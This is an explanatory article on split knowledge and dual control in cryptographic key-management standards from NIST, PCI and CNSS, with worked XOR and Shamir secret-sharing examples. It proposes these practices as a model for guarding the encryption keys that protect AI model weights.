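# Split knowledge and dual control in key management standards, and their use as a model for protecting AI model weights

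## Keys, the people who handle them, and the two rules

Split knowledge and dual control are two rules for handling cryptographic keys, the secret values used to encrypt and decrypt data. Split knowledge means that no one person knows a whole key. Dual control means that sensitive operations, such as loading a key into a device or destroying a key, require at least two people. Banks and card processors work under both rules, and government guidance on key management draws on the same ideas. The rules also offer a possible model for protecting the weights of an advanced AI model, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights can run the model. If a developer encrypts the weights in storage, it can protect them by guarding a few short keys instead of an enormous file, and detailed, audited rules for guarding keys already exist.

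### Keys and the key hierarchy

A key is a string of bits that sets how a cryptographic algorithm behaves. Anyone may look up the algorithm, so secrecy depends on the key. In *Recommendation for Key Management*, a draft of the main key-management guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Barker and Barker (2025) define a key by the fact that only an entity that knows it can reproduce, reverse or verify the operation. They liken a key to the combination of a safe. Like a combination, a key can be copied without being removed, so the owner's key still works and the encrypted file looks the same as before. Keys are also short. A 256-bit key takes 64 characters in hexadecimal, which fit on a slip of paper or in a photograph.

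Organisations usually encrypt large amounts of data on an ordinary computer and keep their most important keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that generates, stores and uses keys without releasing them in cleartext (usable, unencrypted form). A program on the computer generates a random 32-byte data key, encrypts the file with it and sends the key to the HSM. The HSM encrypts the data key under a key-encrypting key, used only to encrypt other keys, and returns the result. The program stores the encrypted data key beside the encrypted file and erases the cleartext key. To read the file later, the program must send the encrypted data key back to the HSM, which decrypts it only if the request is authorised.

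The HSM handles 32 bytes whether the file is one page or several terabytes, and an organisation that replaces its key-encrypting key only has to re-encrypt the data keys. The key-encrypting key stays inside the HSM, but the data key leaves it in cleartext whenever an ordinary computer needs to read the file. While that computer works, its memory holds the data key and usually some of the data. An attacker who controls the machine can copy both without involving the people responsible for the key-encrypting key.

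Adding layers of encryption does not remove the need for people, because every hierarchy ends in a top key that no other key encrypts and that must be protected some other way. Shamir (1979) wrote in *How to Share a Secret* that "further encryptions change the problem rather than solve it". The top key's owner also needs some way to back it up or move it, because an HSM can fail and a second data centre may need the same key. People handle key material during these backups and transfers, and the two rules apply chiefly then. The payment card industry's data security standard, as reproduced on the site WithPCI, limits its version of the requirement to manual key-management operations.

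### Split knowledge

The *PCI SSC Glossary*, from the PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the card industry's security standards, defines split knowledge as a method by which two or more entities separately have parts of a key that individually "convey no knowledge of the resultant cryptographic key". Cutting a key in half fails this test. If a bank gives each of two officers 64 bits of a 128-bit key, each has only 2^64 possibilities left to try, about 18 billion billion, instead of 2^128, and a well-funded attacker can search that many. The data security standard that WithPCI reproduces excludes keys that are simply split in two. It requires the parts to come either from an approved random number generator inside a secure device or from a recognised method of generating shares.

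A key component is one part of a key that its holders can rebuild only with every part. If one component is lost and has no backup, they cannot recover the key. A key share is one of n parts, where any m parts are enough to rebuild the key and any m−1 reveal nothing about it. With five shares and a threshold of three, the holders can still rebuild the key after losing two shares.

Published definitions don't consistently distinguish components from shares. Barker and Barker use "key share" for both, and write k instead of m. (Their glossary gives the condition as k ≥ n, evidently a mistake for k ≤ n.) The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI PIN Security Requirements and Testing Procedures* (2021) defines components and shares separately, but its entry for components also allows "secret share" as a synonym. Anyone comparing the documents has to check each time whether rebuilding the key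 takes all the parts or only some.

A key custodian is the person formally responsible for a component or share. Under the PIN requirements, an authorised custodian must have a signed custodian agreement and a written authorisation for the specific operation, so knowing the code to the cupboard is not enough.

### Dual control, and how it differs

The PCI Security Standards Council defines dual control as a process in which two or more separate entities, usually people, act together to protect sensitive functions or information, so that no single person can access or use the materials. A device might require two passwords from two people, or be kept behind a lock that takes two different physical keys. If a device accepts only one password, the Council lets an organisation split it into two halves of at least five characters each, one for each custodian.

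Giving two people half of a password each can satisfy dual control, even though splitting a key that way fails split knowledge. The more lenient treatment of passwords makes some sense, because a device can refuse further attempts after a few wrong passwords, while someone with a copy of an encrypted file can keep guessing the key without limit.

An m-of-n quorum is a rule that any m of n named people or tokens must take part before an operation proceeds. The operation may be rebuilding a key from shares, or running a command on an HSM that requires three of five administrators' smart cards. In the second case the key stays whole, so the quorum is purely a form of dual control.

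Averin, who assesses payment companies against the card industry's standards, writes in *The Principles of Secure Key Management* that people often mistake one rule for the other. Suppose a safe has two locks, two managers each have the key to one of them, and a sheet of paper inside has a whole cryptographic key printed on it. Neither manager can open the safe alone, so the arrangement provides dual control. Once the safe is open, however, both can read the sheet, and either can memorise or photograph it. Each may then know the whole key, so there is no split knowledge.

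In the reverse case, split knowledge holds but dual control fails. Suppose two custodians each hold one key component on a smart card that only the HSM can read, but the written procedure lets one clerk collect both cards and load the key alone. The clerk never learns either component, so nobody knows the whole key. (The PCI Security Standards Council recognises that a user who enters a key electronically may not know its value.) However, the clerk can still load the key into the wrong device or for a purpose nobody approved, with no second person there to object. If the components were on paper, the clerk would read both while typing them in, and split knowledge would fail as well.

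That last variation shows why the two rules are usually applied together when people handle keys by hand. The Council defines dual control as requiring split knowledge for manual key generation, conveyance, loading, storage and retrieval. The safe with the printed sheet would therefore fail the card industry's version of dual control, although it meets the ordinary meaning. Barker and Barker add a glossary entry for a "split-knowledge procedure" in their draft but give none for dual control. A rule-writer who borrows the term "dual control" needs to state which meaning applies.

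The two rules also protect against different kinds of harm. Barker and Barker count unauthorised disclosure, modification, substitution and use as compromises of sensitive key information. Split knowledge mainly protects against disclosure, and dual control against the other three. Averin notes that an insider who does not know the full key might still alter a system's configuration, load an unauthorised key or bypass a security control.

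Separation of duties is a looser idea than split knowledge or dual control. The PCI Security Standards Council uses the term for dividing the steps of a function among several people. If one officer approves the export of a key and another performs it the next day, the organisation has separated their duties, but the second officer still handles the key alone.

### The threat that the rules address

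Both rules protect against a single insider who is dishonest, coerced or careless. A dishonest employee can sell only one part of a key, which is useless on its own. An extortionist who threatens one custodian can get only that custodian's part. A custodian who leaves a component on a train reveals nothing about the key, though the organisation may no longer be able to rebuild it.

Neither rule stops enough people acting together. Shamir gave the example of a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one share of the signing key. Any three cards let the signing device rebuild the key, sign, and then destroy its temporary copy. An unfaithful executive needs at least two accomplices to forge a signature, but together they can produce a valid one that no bank could tell from an honest one. Three honest executives who approve a payment without understanding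 what it is for also produce a valid signature.

Raising m makes collusion harder, but it slows ordinary work and reduces n−m+1, the number of absent or unwilling people needed to block the operation. Shamir suggested setting n at 2m−1 (in his notation, 2k−1) as a robust compromise. A 3-of-5 scheme still works after a fire destroys two shares, and a thief who steals two shares learns nothing about the key. Storing a single copy of the key would be more secret, but one accident could destroy it, and storing several full copies would give a thief several places to try.

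The number of shares needed for a quorum can differ from the number of people needed. Shamir described a variant of the cheque scheme in which each executive has one share, each vice-president two and the president three. Any three executives can sign, or a vice-president with one executive, or the president alone. A company may have good reasons to want this, but it gives up dual control over everything the president signs, even though its records would correctly state a threshold of three. A requirement for "a 3-of-5 quorum" therefore doesn't guarantee that three people take part unless it also requires a different holder for each share.

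### Where the rules came from

Banks began using the rules for card payments. The US government published the Data Encryption Standard, the first widely used public cipher, in 1977. As card networks grew in the 1970s and 1980s, Averin writes, financial institutions realised that managing keys mattered as much as the cryptography. With a cipher of this kind, both ends of a link need the same secret key, and someone has to deliver it. The PCI Security Standards Council still defines manual key-loading as entry from a printed form by means such as "buttons, thumb wheels, or a keyboard". Armed forces have a similar practice called two-person integrity, in which two people together handle the most sensitive key material.

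George Blakley and Adi Shamir independently developed the theory of sharing a secret among several people in 1979. Blakley presented his method at a computing conference in June. Shamir published his in November and credited Blakley with a different and somewhat less efficient scheme. Shamir began with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that opens only when six or more of them are present. With padlocks, every group of five must face at least one lock that none of them can open, and each of the other six scientists must have a key to it. There are 462 groups of five, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. Shamir's scheme uses arithmetic instead of locks and gives each scientist a single number no longer than the secret.

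### What the three main sets of rules govern

Barker and Barker's NIST guidance on organisational practice is for federal agencies that use cryptography to protect controlled unclassified information. Other organisations may follow it voluntarily. It applies to national security systems only with the approval of the officials responsible for them. The text is a draft of the sixth revision, and the fifth remains in effect until NIST completes the sixth.

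FIPS 140-3 is the federal standard for cryptographic modules, meaning the hardware, software or firmware within a defined boundary that performs cryptographic operations and holds keys. Accredited laboratories test modules against the standard, and an official programme then validates those that meet it.

The PCI PIN requirements govern how companies process cardholders' PINs, and manage the keys that protect them, in transactions at cash machines and shop terminals. They rely partly on device validation. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *PTS PIN Security Requirements Technical FAQs for use with Version 3* (2021), an HSM used for acquiring PIN transactions needs either the Council's own approval or certification at Level 3 or higher under FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of FIPS 140-3. The Council also regulates the people and procedures around the HSM, because one employee could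 hold every administrator's card even if the device is certified. In September 2026 it published a separate standard for key management operations. According to *PCI KMO v1.0* (2026), by the security consultancy usd, the new standard covers the processes and responsibilities around keys, leaves the strength of the modules to other programmes, and does not replace the PIN requirements.

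## How NIST says a key must be split

NIST's main key-management guide, Special Publication 800-57 Part 1, sets out the conditions for split knowledge. NIST published Revision 5 in 2020 and took comments on Barker and Barker's draft of Revision 6 until 5 February 2026. The call for those comments is the latest news item on NIST's *Key Management* page. *What Is Key Management and Why Does It Matter?*, an undated article by the security consultancy Encryption Consulting, advises readers to follow Revision 5 because Revision 6 is not yet final. The rules for splitting a key are nearly the same in both versions, but the glossaries differ.

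In both documents, "shall" marks something an organisation must do to claim conformance, and "should" marks an important recommendation. Most of the sentences about splitting keys use "shall", but they apply only if the organisation chooses to split the key.

### The no-information rule

When an organisation uses split-knowledge procedures, Barker and Barker require that the key exist outside a cryptographic module only as multiple shares, a term they use to include components. The key may be whole inside the module, which needs the whole key to use it. A module can generate the key, split it and export the shares, or the organisation can generate the shares separately, in which case the key doesn't exist until a module combines them.

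If it takes k shares to rebuild the key, NIST requires that any k−1 of them give "no information about the original key other than, possibly, its length". A custodian with a 128-bit component can guess that the key has 128 bits, but this is harmless because the name of the encryption algorithm often reveals the length anyway.

"No information" is a stronger condition than "not enough information to find the key". Suppose a share reveals only that the first bit of a 128-bit key is 1. An attacker still has 2^127 possible keys, far too many to try, but the share doesn't meet the stronger condition because it rules out half of the possible keys. The stronger condition has the practical advantage of not depending on how fast computers are. Someone with k−1 shares and unlimited computing power knows no more about the key than someone with no shares.

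### Why joining two halves is not enough

Both versions of the guide rule out simple concatenation, which means placing the parts end to end. Their example is a 128-bit key made from two 64-bit shares, split the same way as the bank officers' key earlier. The holder of one half can test each of the 2^64 possible values of the other half by decrypting a file with the resulting key and checking whether the output makes sense.

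At a trillion keys a second, searching all 2^64 possibilities takes about 213 days, and on average the right key turns up halfway through. Searching 2^128 possibilities at the same speed takes about 10^19 years. Cutting the key in half makes the search 2^64 times easier for a custodian, because each bit the custodian already knows halves the number of keys left to try.

Adding custodians makes this worse. If an organisation cuts the same key into four 32-bit pieces, three dishonest custodians need to try at most 2^32 values, about 4.3 billion, to find the fourth piece. At a trillion keys a second, this takes less than a hundredth of a second.

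Cutting a 256-bit key into two halves breaks the no-information rule because each custodian knows half of the key, even though searching the remaining 2^128 possibilities is infeasible. Barker and Barker also require each share carried by hand to have at least the security strength the key itself needs, so 128-bit halves are inadequate for an organisation that needs 256-bit strength.

### Splitting a key into components with XOR

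The simplest method that passes the test uses exclusive-or (XOR), an operation that compares two bits and gives 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. XORing a number with the same random number twice restores the original number, because the second XOR cancels the first.

For example, to split an 8-bit key, K, a module picks the first component, C1, at random from the 256 possible 8-bit numbers. It then calculates the second component as C2 = K XOR C1.

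| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Key, K | 10110010 |
| First component, C1 (random) | 01101100 |
| Second component, C2 = K XOR C1 | 11011110 |

To rebuild the key, the module calculates C1 XOR C2. The first bits, 0 and 1, differ, so they give 1. The second bits, 1 and 1, match, so they give 0. Doing this for all eight bits gives 10110010, the original key.

The holder of C1 learns nothing about the key, because the module picked C1 without reference to it. The holder of C2 also learns nothing, even though the module calculated C2 from the key. For any candidate key X, exactly one value of C1 would have produced the component 11011110, and that value is X XOR 11011110. For example, C1 must have been 11011110 if the key were 00000000, and 00100001 if the key were 11111111.

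The module was equally likely to pick each of the 256 values of C1. Every candidate key therefore had the same chance of producing the component that the custodian holds:

P(C2 = 11011110 | K = X) = 1/256 for every X.

Seeing C2 gives the custodian no reason to prefer one key to another, so if all 256 keys were equally likely beforehand, they still are. The same is true of a 128-bit key, where each component on its own leaves all 2^128 keys equally likely.

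For three custodians, the module picks C1 and C2 at random and calculates C3 = K XOR C1 XOR C2. Any two custodians together know nothing about K, because it could be any key, depending on the third component.

The proof depends on C1 being random. If C1 comes from a faulty generator that can produce only a million different values, the holder of C2 has at most a million keys to try, however long the key is. Each split also needs fresh random numbers. If a module uses the same C1 to split two keys, K and L, someone who holds the second component of each can XOR them. C1 cancels out and leaves K XOR L, so if they later learn one key, they can calculate the other.

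### Splitting a key into threshold shares

Recovering a key split with XOR takes every component. Shamir's scheme, used in the earlier example of company cheques, gives the same secrecy but needs only some of the custodians to take part. With a threshold of two, it works because two points are needed to determine a straight line.

A small example uses arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The available numbers are 0 to 10. Let the secret be 7, and let any two of three custodians be able to rebuild it. The module picks a random slope, here 3, and uses the line

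f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11).

The first custodian receives f(1) = 10. The second receives f(2) = 13, which is 2 modulo 11, and the third receives f(3) = 16, which is 5 modulo 11. The secret is f(0), which the module gives to nobody.

The first and second custodians can rebuild the secret by finding the slope of the line. Their shares differ by 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11, so one step back from the first share gives 10 − 3 = 7. The second and third custodians get the same slope from 5 − 2 = 3, and two steps back from the second share give 2 − 6 = −4, which is also 7 modulo 11. The first and third shares are two steps apart and differ by 5 − 10 = −5, or 6 modulo 11. Half of 6 gives a slope of 3, so the secret is again 7.

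The first custodian alone knows only that the secret and the slope add up to 10 modulo 11. For example, the secret could be 0 with a slope of 10, or 1 with a slope of 9. Each of the 11 possible secrets matches exactly one slope, and the module was equally likely to pick any slope, so the share leaves every secret as likely as it was before. The same is true of each of the other two custodians' shares.

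Small mistakes in the scheme can break this proof. The random choice of slope has to include 0, even though a flat line gives every custodian the secret itself as a share. If a programmer excluded 0, the first custodian, who holds 10, would know that the secret is not 10. Working modulo 10 would also leak information, which a prime such as 11 avoids. The second custodian's share is the secret plus twice the slope. Twice the slope is always even, so modulo 10 the share is odd exactly when the secret is odd, and the custodian learns one bit of the secret.

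Real keys are much larger numbers, so an implementation can use a prime larger than any possible key, or split the key one byte at a time using special arithmetic on 256 values. For a threshold of m, the module replaces the line with a curve that has m−1 random coefficients. Any m points determine the curve, but with only m−1 points, every value of the secret is still equally likely.

The two methods fit NIST's two ways of creating shares differently. Custodians can generate XOR components independently, because whatever the components combine to is the key. Threshold shares must lie on one line, and three independently chosen numbers are unlikely to. In the modulo 11 example, they don't ten times in eleven, and different pairs of custodians would then rebuild different secrets. An organisation that wants threshold shares will usually generate the key in a module and split it there, unless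 the custodians run a further protocol to coordinate their choices.

### Generating and delivering the shares

The device that splits a key holds the whole key, so if an employee splits one on a laptop, anyone who controls the laptop can copy the whole key before the custodians receive their shares. Barker and Barker therefore require organisations to generate all keys and shares in a FIPS 140-3-validated cryptographic module, or to obtain them from another source that the US government approves for protecting national security information. Revision 5 has the same requirement.

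The sentence that confines the whole key to a module omits the word "validated", which appears in the sentence on generating keys. Anyone copying the rule could add it. A module can also be software running on a general-purpose computer, so the rule doesn't by itself keep the whole key in tamper-resistant hardware.

The organisation must distribute each share separately to its intended recipient and protect it on the way, either by encrypting it or by using physical security procedures. Each share needs this protection even though it reveals nothing by itself, because a thief can collect shares over time. In the modulo 11 example, if a thief publishes the first custodian's share, either of the other two custodians can rebuild the secret alone.

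Barker and Barker add conditions on the people involved. An authorised source must distribute the key material, and authorised recipients must receive it. Both the generator and the recipient must trust anyone who distributes it in cleartext. If the organisation uses a symmetric key to encrypt a share for manual delivery, the draft requires that key to be a key-encrypting key shared with the intended recipient. Revision 5 requires only that the organisation use the key for nothing else. The draft's condition fits the purpose of splitting better, because encrypting every share under one key that all the custodians have would let any of them read every share.

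Neither version defines "separately", so one courier could make two trips. Barker and Barker give the purpose in their section on transit, where they want shares handled "so that no single individual can acquire access to all key shares". That limit is right for components but too weak for threshold shares, because a courier who opens two envelopes in a 2-of-3 scheme can rebuild the key without the third. If any m shares are enough to rebuild the key, no individual should have access to more than m−1.

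Secrecy also doesn't guarantee that the custodians rebuild the right key. In the XOR example, suppose the first custodian changes the first bit of C1 and enters 11101100. The module then gets 00110010, the original key with its first bit changed. The custodian has altered the key predictably without knowing it. A mistyped digit also changes the key, and in a threshold scheme a wrong share produces a wrong key.

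Barker and Barker address this by separately requiring a check of the integrity of key information after delivery. The sender can include a code calculated from the information, or some known data encrypted with the key so that the recipient can check that the key works. For manual delivery under physical protection, the code may be a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a short checksum that catches accidental errors but not deliberate changes.

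If an organisation prints a 32-bit error-detection code (CRC) of the whole key on every custodian's sheet, each custodian can rule out all but one in about 4.3 billion keys. That breaks the rule that a custodian's share must give no information about the key, even though 2^96 candidates remain for a 128-bit key. A CRC of each share, given only to the person who holds that share, gives that person no new information.

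### When NIST requires splitting

NIST doesn't require an organisation to split its keys. Barker and Barker list several ways to keep secret key information confidential, and the organisation may choose among them. Revision 5 has essentially the same lists.

| Situation | Permitted protection | Is splitting on the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Manual transit | Encryption, splitting into shares, or physical and procedural protection such as a trusted courier | Yes, as one of three options |
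| Automated distribution over a network | Encryption | No. An organisation may send shares, but must encrypt them |
| Storage | Encryption using a validated module, physical protection by a validated module, or secure storage such as a safe | No |

An agency could conform without using split knowledge. It could give a whole cleartext key to one trusted courier, if the physical and procedural protection were appropriate, or keep a whole key on paper in a safe with controlled access. The strict rules on shares apply only if the agency chooses to split the key.

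The storage list also affects organisations that split their keys, because Barker and Barker count shares as secret information that needs confidentiality. Each stored share therefore still needs encryption, a validated module or secure storage. However, the list doesn't require a different safe for each share. If two shares are kept in separate envelopes in the same safe, one person who can open it could get the whole key.

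In the draft's new section on storage media, Barker and Barker come closer to recommending a split. They recommend against printing a key in cleartext, but say only that an organisation "could" encrypt a printed key, split it into components or handle it under dual control. For the top key of a storage hierarchy, they require secure offline storage if the storage system doesn't protect the key, but they mention a safe with dual access control only as an example.

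Both versions have a firmer rule for keys that protect only stored information. An organisation must not distribute these keys except for backup or to other authorised entities that may need the information. If a developer adopted this rule, it would cover a key-encrypting key for stored model weights. The developer would have reason to split the key when making a backup or setting up a second authorised site, but not in everyday use.

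### What the draft changes in the definitions

In the draft, Barker and Barker introduce the term "split-knowledge procedure" for establishing a key from multiple shares, "each of which is only known by a single entity", and require an approved method for combining the shares. The term replaces Revision 5's entry for "split knowledge", which described splitting a key into n shares that each give no knowledge of the key.

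The new definition is clearer about secrecy between custodians, because the old one didn't specify who knows each share. But it doesn't require the entities to be different. One person who knows both shares of a key and tells nobody would meet the definition but defeat its purpose. The glossary also defines an entity as a person, organisation, device or process, so two programs run by the same administrator could count as two entities. A rule meant to involve two people has to specify people and require each share to go to a different person.

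The reference to an approved method is also new. NIST considers a method approved if a federal standard or a NIST recommendation specifies it or adopts it by reference. Neither the glossary entry nor the paragraph on splitting keys names an approved method. The paragraph describes the result a method must achieve and rules out concatenation. A rule for auditors would do better to name the permitted methods.

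The mistaken condition k ≥ n in the draft's definition of "key share" also appears in Revision 5. Rebuilding a key can't take more shares than exist, so the printed condition works only when k = n, meaning that every share is needed. Read literally, the definition excludes a 2-of-3 scheme. Revision 5 gives the correct condition, k "less than or equal to n", in its entry for "split knowledge", but the draft drops that entry.

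The corrected condition also needs a lower limit, which makes it 2 ≤ k ≤ n. If k were 1, any single share would be enough to rebuild the key, and the rule about k−1 shares would apply only to someone with no shares. The separate requirement that each share reveal nothing excludes this case.

Dropping the old entry also removes a kind of split knowledge in which nobody rebuilds the key. In Revision 5, the holders may combine their shares or "perform independent cryptographic operations" on the data, each with their own share. For instance, one officer could encrypt a file with one key, and a second officer could encrypt the result with another. Reading the file would take both keys, but no device would need to hold a combined key. The draft's definition covers only procedures that combine shares into a key. It doesn't forbid the other approach, but an organisation using it could no longer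 cite NIST's glossary to show that it counts as split knowledge.

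## Federal rules that require more than one person

Barker and Barker do not define dual control in their draft, so an agency must consult other documents to learn when a second person must take part. For automated key management, they refer readers to two companion publications, SP 800-130 and SP 800-152, which use the term "multiparty control". SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, uses "dual authorization", and the US rules for classified keys use "two-person integrity".

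Most of the unclassified rules make the second person optional, but an agency can set a stricter rule. Part 2 of SP 800-57 helps organisations write a key-management policy and a practices statement, which sets out who is responsible for each function and under what rules.

### What a system's designer must document

A key-management system consists of the computers, software, cryptographic modules and staff roles that an organisation uses to manage its keys. *A Framework for Designing Cryptographic Key Management Systems* (Barker, Smid and colleagues, 2013) lists the topics that a designer must cover when specifying such a system for a company or the government.

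They describe multiparty control as a rule that several entities must cooperate to perform a function. The system can enforce it by refusing to act until k of n entities have logged in and shown that they are authorised. (Their k is the m of an m-of-n quorum.)

Barker and colleagues treat key splitting as one technique for multiparty control. They note that organisations have used it for root and master keys, whose compromise "would result in a major disaster", and that the shares often enter or leave the system in cleartext for backup.

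The designer "shall specify all functions that require multiparty control" and give k and n for each. The designer must also list every key that the system splits, with its k and n, and give "any known rationale" for why k participants are enough and k−1 are not. For a 3-of-5 quorum on an HSM, the rationale might be that the access-control software counts distinct accounts and blocks the command if there are fewer than three. For a key split 3-of-5 with Shamir's scheme, it would be the proof that two shares leave every possible key equally likely.

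The designer must also explain how multiparty control continues while the organisation transports and stores backed-up keys. Without that control, one administrator could bypass the quorum on the working HSM by taking the backup.

All of these requirements are only duties to document. A designer could comply by listing no functions under multiparty control, or by giving no rationale if they know of none. Barker and colleagues go further only in recommending that a highly sensitive function require at least two individuals to log in. Elsewhere they write of "entities", which again need not be people, so a buyer has to check the documentation to see what the system counts.

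### What a federal system must do

*A Profile for U.S. Federal Cryptographic Key Management Systems* (Barker, Smid and Branstad, 2015) turns the framework into rules for systems that federal agencies or their contractors run. Besides "shall" and "should", it uses "could" for optional features. Some rules depend on the system's impact level, which is Low, Moderate or High according to how much harm a security failure could do to the agency's work, its assets or individuals.

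| Subject | Low and Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|
| Multiparty control of certificate authority keys | "should use" | "shall support" |
| Multiparty control of security domain authority functions | "should use" | "should use" |
| Key splitting as a means of multiparty control | "could use" | "could use" |
| Documenting k and n | "shall specify" | "shall specify" |
| Barring the audit administrator from all other roles except user | "shall ensure" | "shall ensure" |

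A certificate authority signs the digital certificates that identify the owner of a public key. Anyone who misuses its signing key can impersonate the people and websites it certifies. A security domain authority decides, among other things, whether a key may move to a system that protects it less well.

The only mandatory rule on multiparty control itself is that a High system "shall support multiparty control for managing and using Certificate Authority keys". This is weaker than it looks, because the first meaning of "support" in the profile's glossary is to be capable of providing a service. An agency could buy an HSM that can require three of five administrators, set it to require only one, and argue that the system still supports multiparty control. An auditor could reject that argument, because the glossary also defines "support" as "to fulfill requirements". The recommendation for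 Low and Moderate systems has the stronger verb, "use", which would be the safer choice for anyone borrowing the clause.

It is also unclear whether conformance to the profile requires following the rule on certificate authority keys. Barker and colleagues write that only the framework requirements and the non-conditional profile requirements are necessary for conformance, and this rule is conditional because it applies only at High. But another numbered requirement is that federal systems satisfy all the profile requirements. The sensible reading is that a conditional rule binds a system once its condition holds.

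The mandatory rule doesn't cover a key-encrypting key for stored files. Barker and colleagues are particularly concerned about the keys that a system uses to protect other keys, such as those in a database, and recommend multiparty control for "highly sensitive applications", but their numbered requirement covers only certificate authority keys. An agency could therefore let one officer manage the top key of a storage hierarchy alone, even in a High system, without breaking the rule.

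In the profile, Barker and colleagues let cleartext secret keys enter or leave a cryptographic module only in Low systems, and require encryption in Moderate and High systems. An agency that follows the profile therefore can't protect a printed cleartext key with dual control alone in a Moderate or High system, although Barker and Barker permit this in their draft. The encryption requirement covers "all cryptographic keys" but doesn't mention shares, so it is less clear whether custodians may still carry shares in cleartext.

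A quorum also fails if the system can't distinguish between its members. For Moderate and High systems, Barker and colleagues require support for identity-based authentication, which checks who a person is. A Low system may rely on role-based authentication, which checks only that someone is entitled to act in a role. If several administrators share the password for a role, one of them could log in twice and be counted as two people.

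The profile's definition of key splitting needs correcting before anyone copies it. It requires k, the number of shares needed to reconstruct the key, to be less than n, the total number of shares. This excludes a key that needs all its shares, such as one split into XOR components. No working scheme meets both this condition and the misprinted one in Barker and Barker's draft.

### Dual authorization in SP 800-53

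NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) is a catalogue of safeguards for whole information systems, and NIST also draws on it for its control overlays for AI systems. Its main entry on requiring more than one person is AC-3(2), an optional addition to the control on access enforcement. An organisation that adopts it must "enforce dual authorization" for the privileged commands or other actions that the organisation chooses to list, according to the text reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*. An organisation that lists only the deletion of user accounts has implemented AC-3(2), even if one administrator can still export keys alone.

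Two authorised individuals must approve a listed action before the system carries it out. They don't have to be in the same room or approve at the same time. The text doesn't specify whether the requester counts as one of the two, so an action could need approval from either one other person or two. A rule for key exports should specify how many.

NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the duty, because two people who always approve each other's requests may collude. In the profile, Barker and colleagues also recommend rotating staff through every role except ordinary user.

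Under the older wording reproduced in Tenable's *AC 3(2)*, organisations "do not require dual authorization mechanisms when immediate responses are necessary" for public and environmental safety. Under the current text, they should instead consider the risk that the mechanism creates in such emergencies. This is better for key management, because a standing exemption would let an insider act alone by declaring an emergency.

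NIST applies the same idea to four more specific kinds of action:

- AU-9(5), which Tenable also reproduces, covers moving or deleting audit records.
- CP-9(7) covers deleting or destroying backups.
- MP-6(7) covers sanitising storage media, which means erasing them so that nobody can recover the data.
- CM-5(4) covers changes to system components and configuration.

In each case the organisation again chooses which records, backups, media or components to include. The control on configuration changes matters most for a quorum, because an administrator who can change the threshold from three to one can then act alone. The control on audit records stops the same administrator from deleting the evidence without a second person. For backups, media and configuration changes, NIST also expects both people to have the expertise to judge whether the action is correct. In its discussion of AC-3(2),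 NIST asks only that they be authorised.

None of the five controls is in NIST's Low, Moderate or High baseline, the set of controls that an agency starts from at each impact level and then adjusts. CSF Tools' *AC-3*, an online reference to the catalogue's previous revision, also shows no baseline for AC-3(2). An agency may add any of the five if it finds a need for them when assessing its own risks. Barker and colleagues' profile gives AC-3(2) more force in one place by citing it beside the mandatory rule on certificate authority keys.

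NIST has a less open-ended version for contractors that hold controlled unclassified information. Requirement 3.1.1e of SP 800-172, as worded in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.1.1e*, makes them use dual authorization for "critical or sensitive system and organizational operations" affecting that information. It applies only if a federal agency includes it in a contract or similar agreement. An AI developer with such a contract would have to apply it to the government's information, but not to its own model weights unless they also counted as controlled unclassified information.

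The catalogue's control on separation of duties, AC-5, is in the Moderate and High baselines. It requires an organisation to identify duties that different people should perform and to set their access rights accordingly. The profile also requires separation of duties at every impact level, because it bars an audit administrator from holding any other role except user.

If an administrator exports a key without permission, separation of duties means a colleague who reviews the logs may find the export, but by then the administrator has a copy and the disclosure can't be undone. Dual authorization would have stopped the command from running. It is therefore the better model for operations that release a key, while separation of duties is useful for checking that the quorum is working as intended.

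### Two-person integrity for classified keys

The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), a US government body, sets security policy for national security systems, which NIST's guidance doesn't normally cover. Its public glossary defines two-person integrity as storing and handling material so that nobody can access it alone. At least two authorised people must be present, and each must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures in the task they are doing.

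The US military applies the rule chiefly to Top Secret keys. Two combination locks can enforce it in storage if no one person knows both combinations. When the custodians take the material out, they must keep it and each other in sight. The CNSS glossary uses a related term, "no-lone zone", for a room where two or more cleared people must stay within sight of each other whenever anyone is working there.

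Members of an ordinary quorum may approve something they don't understand, and requiring each person to be able to detect a mistake addresses this weakness. A security guard with the right clearance but no knowledge of key loading couldn't serve as the second person, since the guard wouldn't notice if the custodian loaded the key into the wrong device. An organisation can train and test its custodians to recognise mistakes, but an HSM can detect only that someone has presented a valid card or password.

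Two-person integrity doesn't provide split knowledge. As with the two-lock safe, either person may be able to memorise a printed key, even while the other watches.

Federal documents use "two-person control" in different senses. NIST gives it as another name for dual authorization, which two people can provide by approving a command from different cities. The CNSS glossary defines it as continuous surveillance, by at least two qualified people, of material used to control nuclear weapons. A rule that requires "two-person control" without defining it could mean either.

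The table compares these terms with dual control as the PCI Security Standards Council defines it.

| Term | What it forbids | Knowledge, action or presence |
|---|---|---|
| Multiparty control (SP 800-130 and SP 800-152) | Performing a listed function with fewer than k of n authorised entities | Action. Key splitting adds a limit on knowledge |
| Dual authorization (SP 800-53) | Carrying out a listed action without two people's approval | Action |
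| Two-person integrity (CNSS) | Being alone with the protected material | Presence, with someone able to spot a wrong act |
| Dual control (card industry) | Using or gaining access to protected material alone | Action. Manual key handling adds a limit on knowledge |

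## What FIPS 140-3 validation tests

Barker and Barker's draft confines a whole key to a cryptographic module, so an organisation that follows it relies on the module to control who can enter or remove a key. FIPS 140-3 sets the requirements for that control. At its two highest levels, a module may accept a cleartext key only as two or more components, and it must authenticate an operator separately for each one. But FIPS 140-3 doesn't require a quorum of operators for any service, so even a module at the highest level can let one administrator import encrypted keys, use them and destroy them.

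### Where the requirements are

FIPS 140-2 set out its own security requirements, but FIPS 140-3 refers to two international standards instead, as NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards* explains. ISO/IEC 19790 contains the requirements for modules. ISO/IEC 24759 lists the evidence a vendor must supply for each requirement and the checks a laboratory must carry out. NIST changes some of the details through its SP 800-140 series and publishes implementation guidance on how to interpret the rest. ISO sells both standards, so outsiders who want to know exactly what a certificate covers usually have to buy them.

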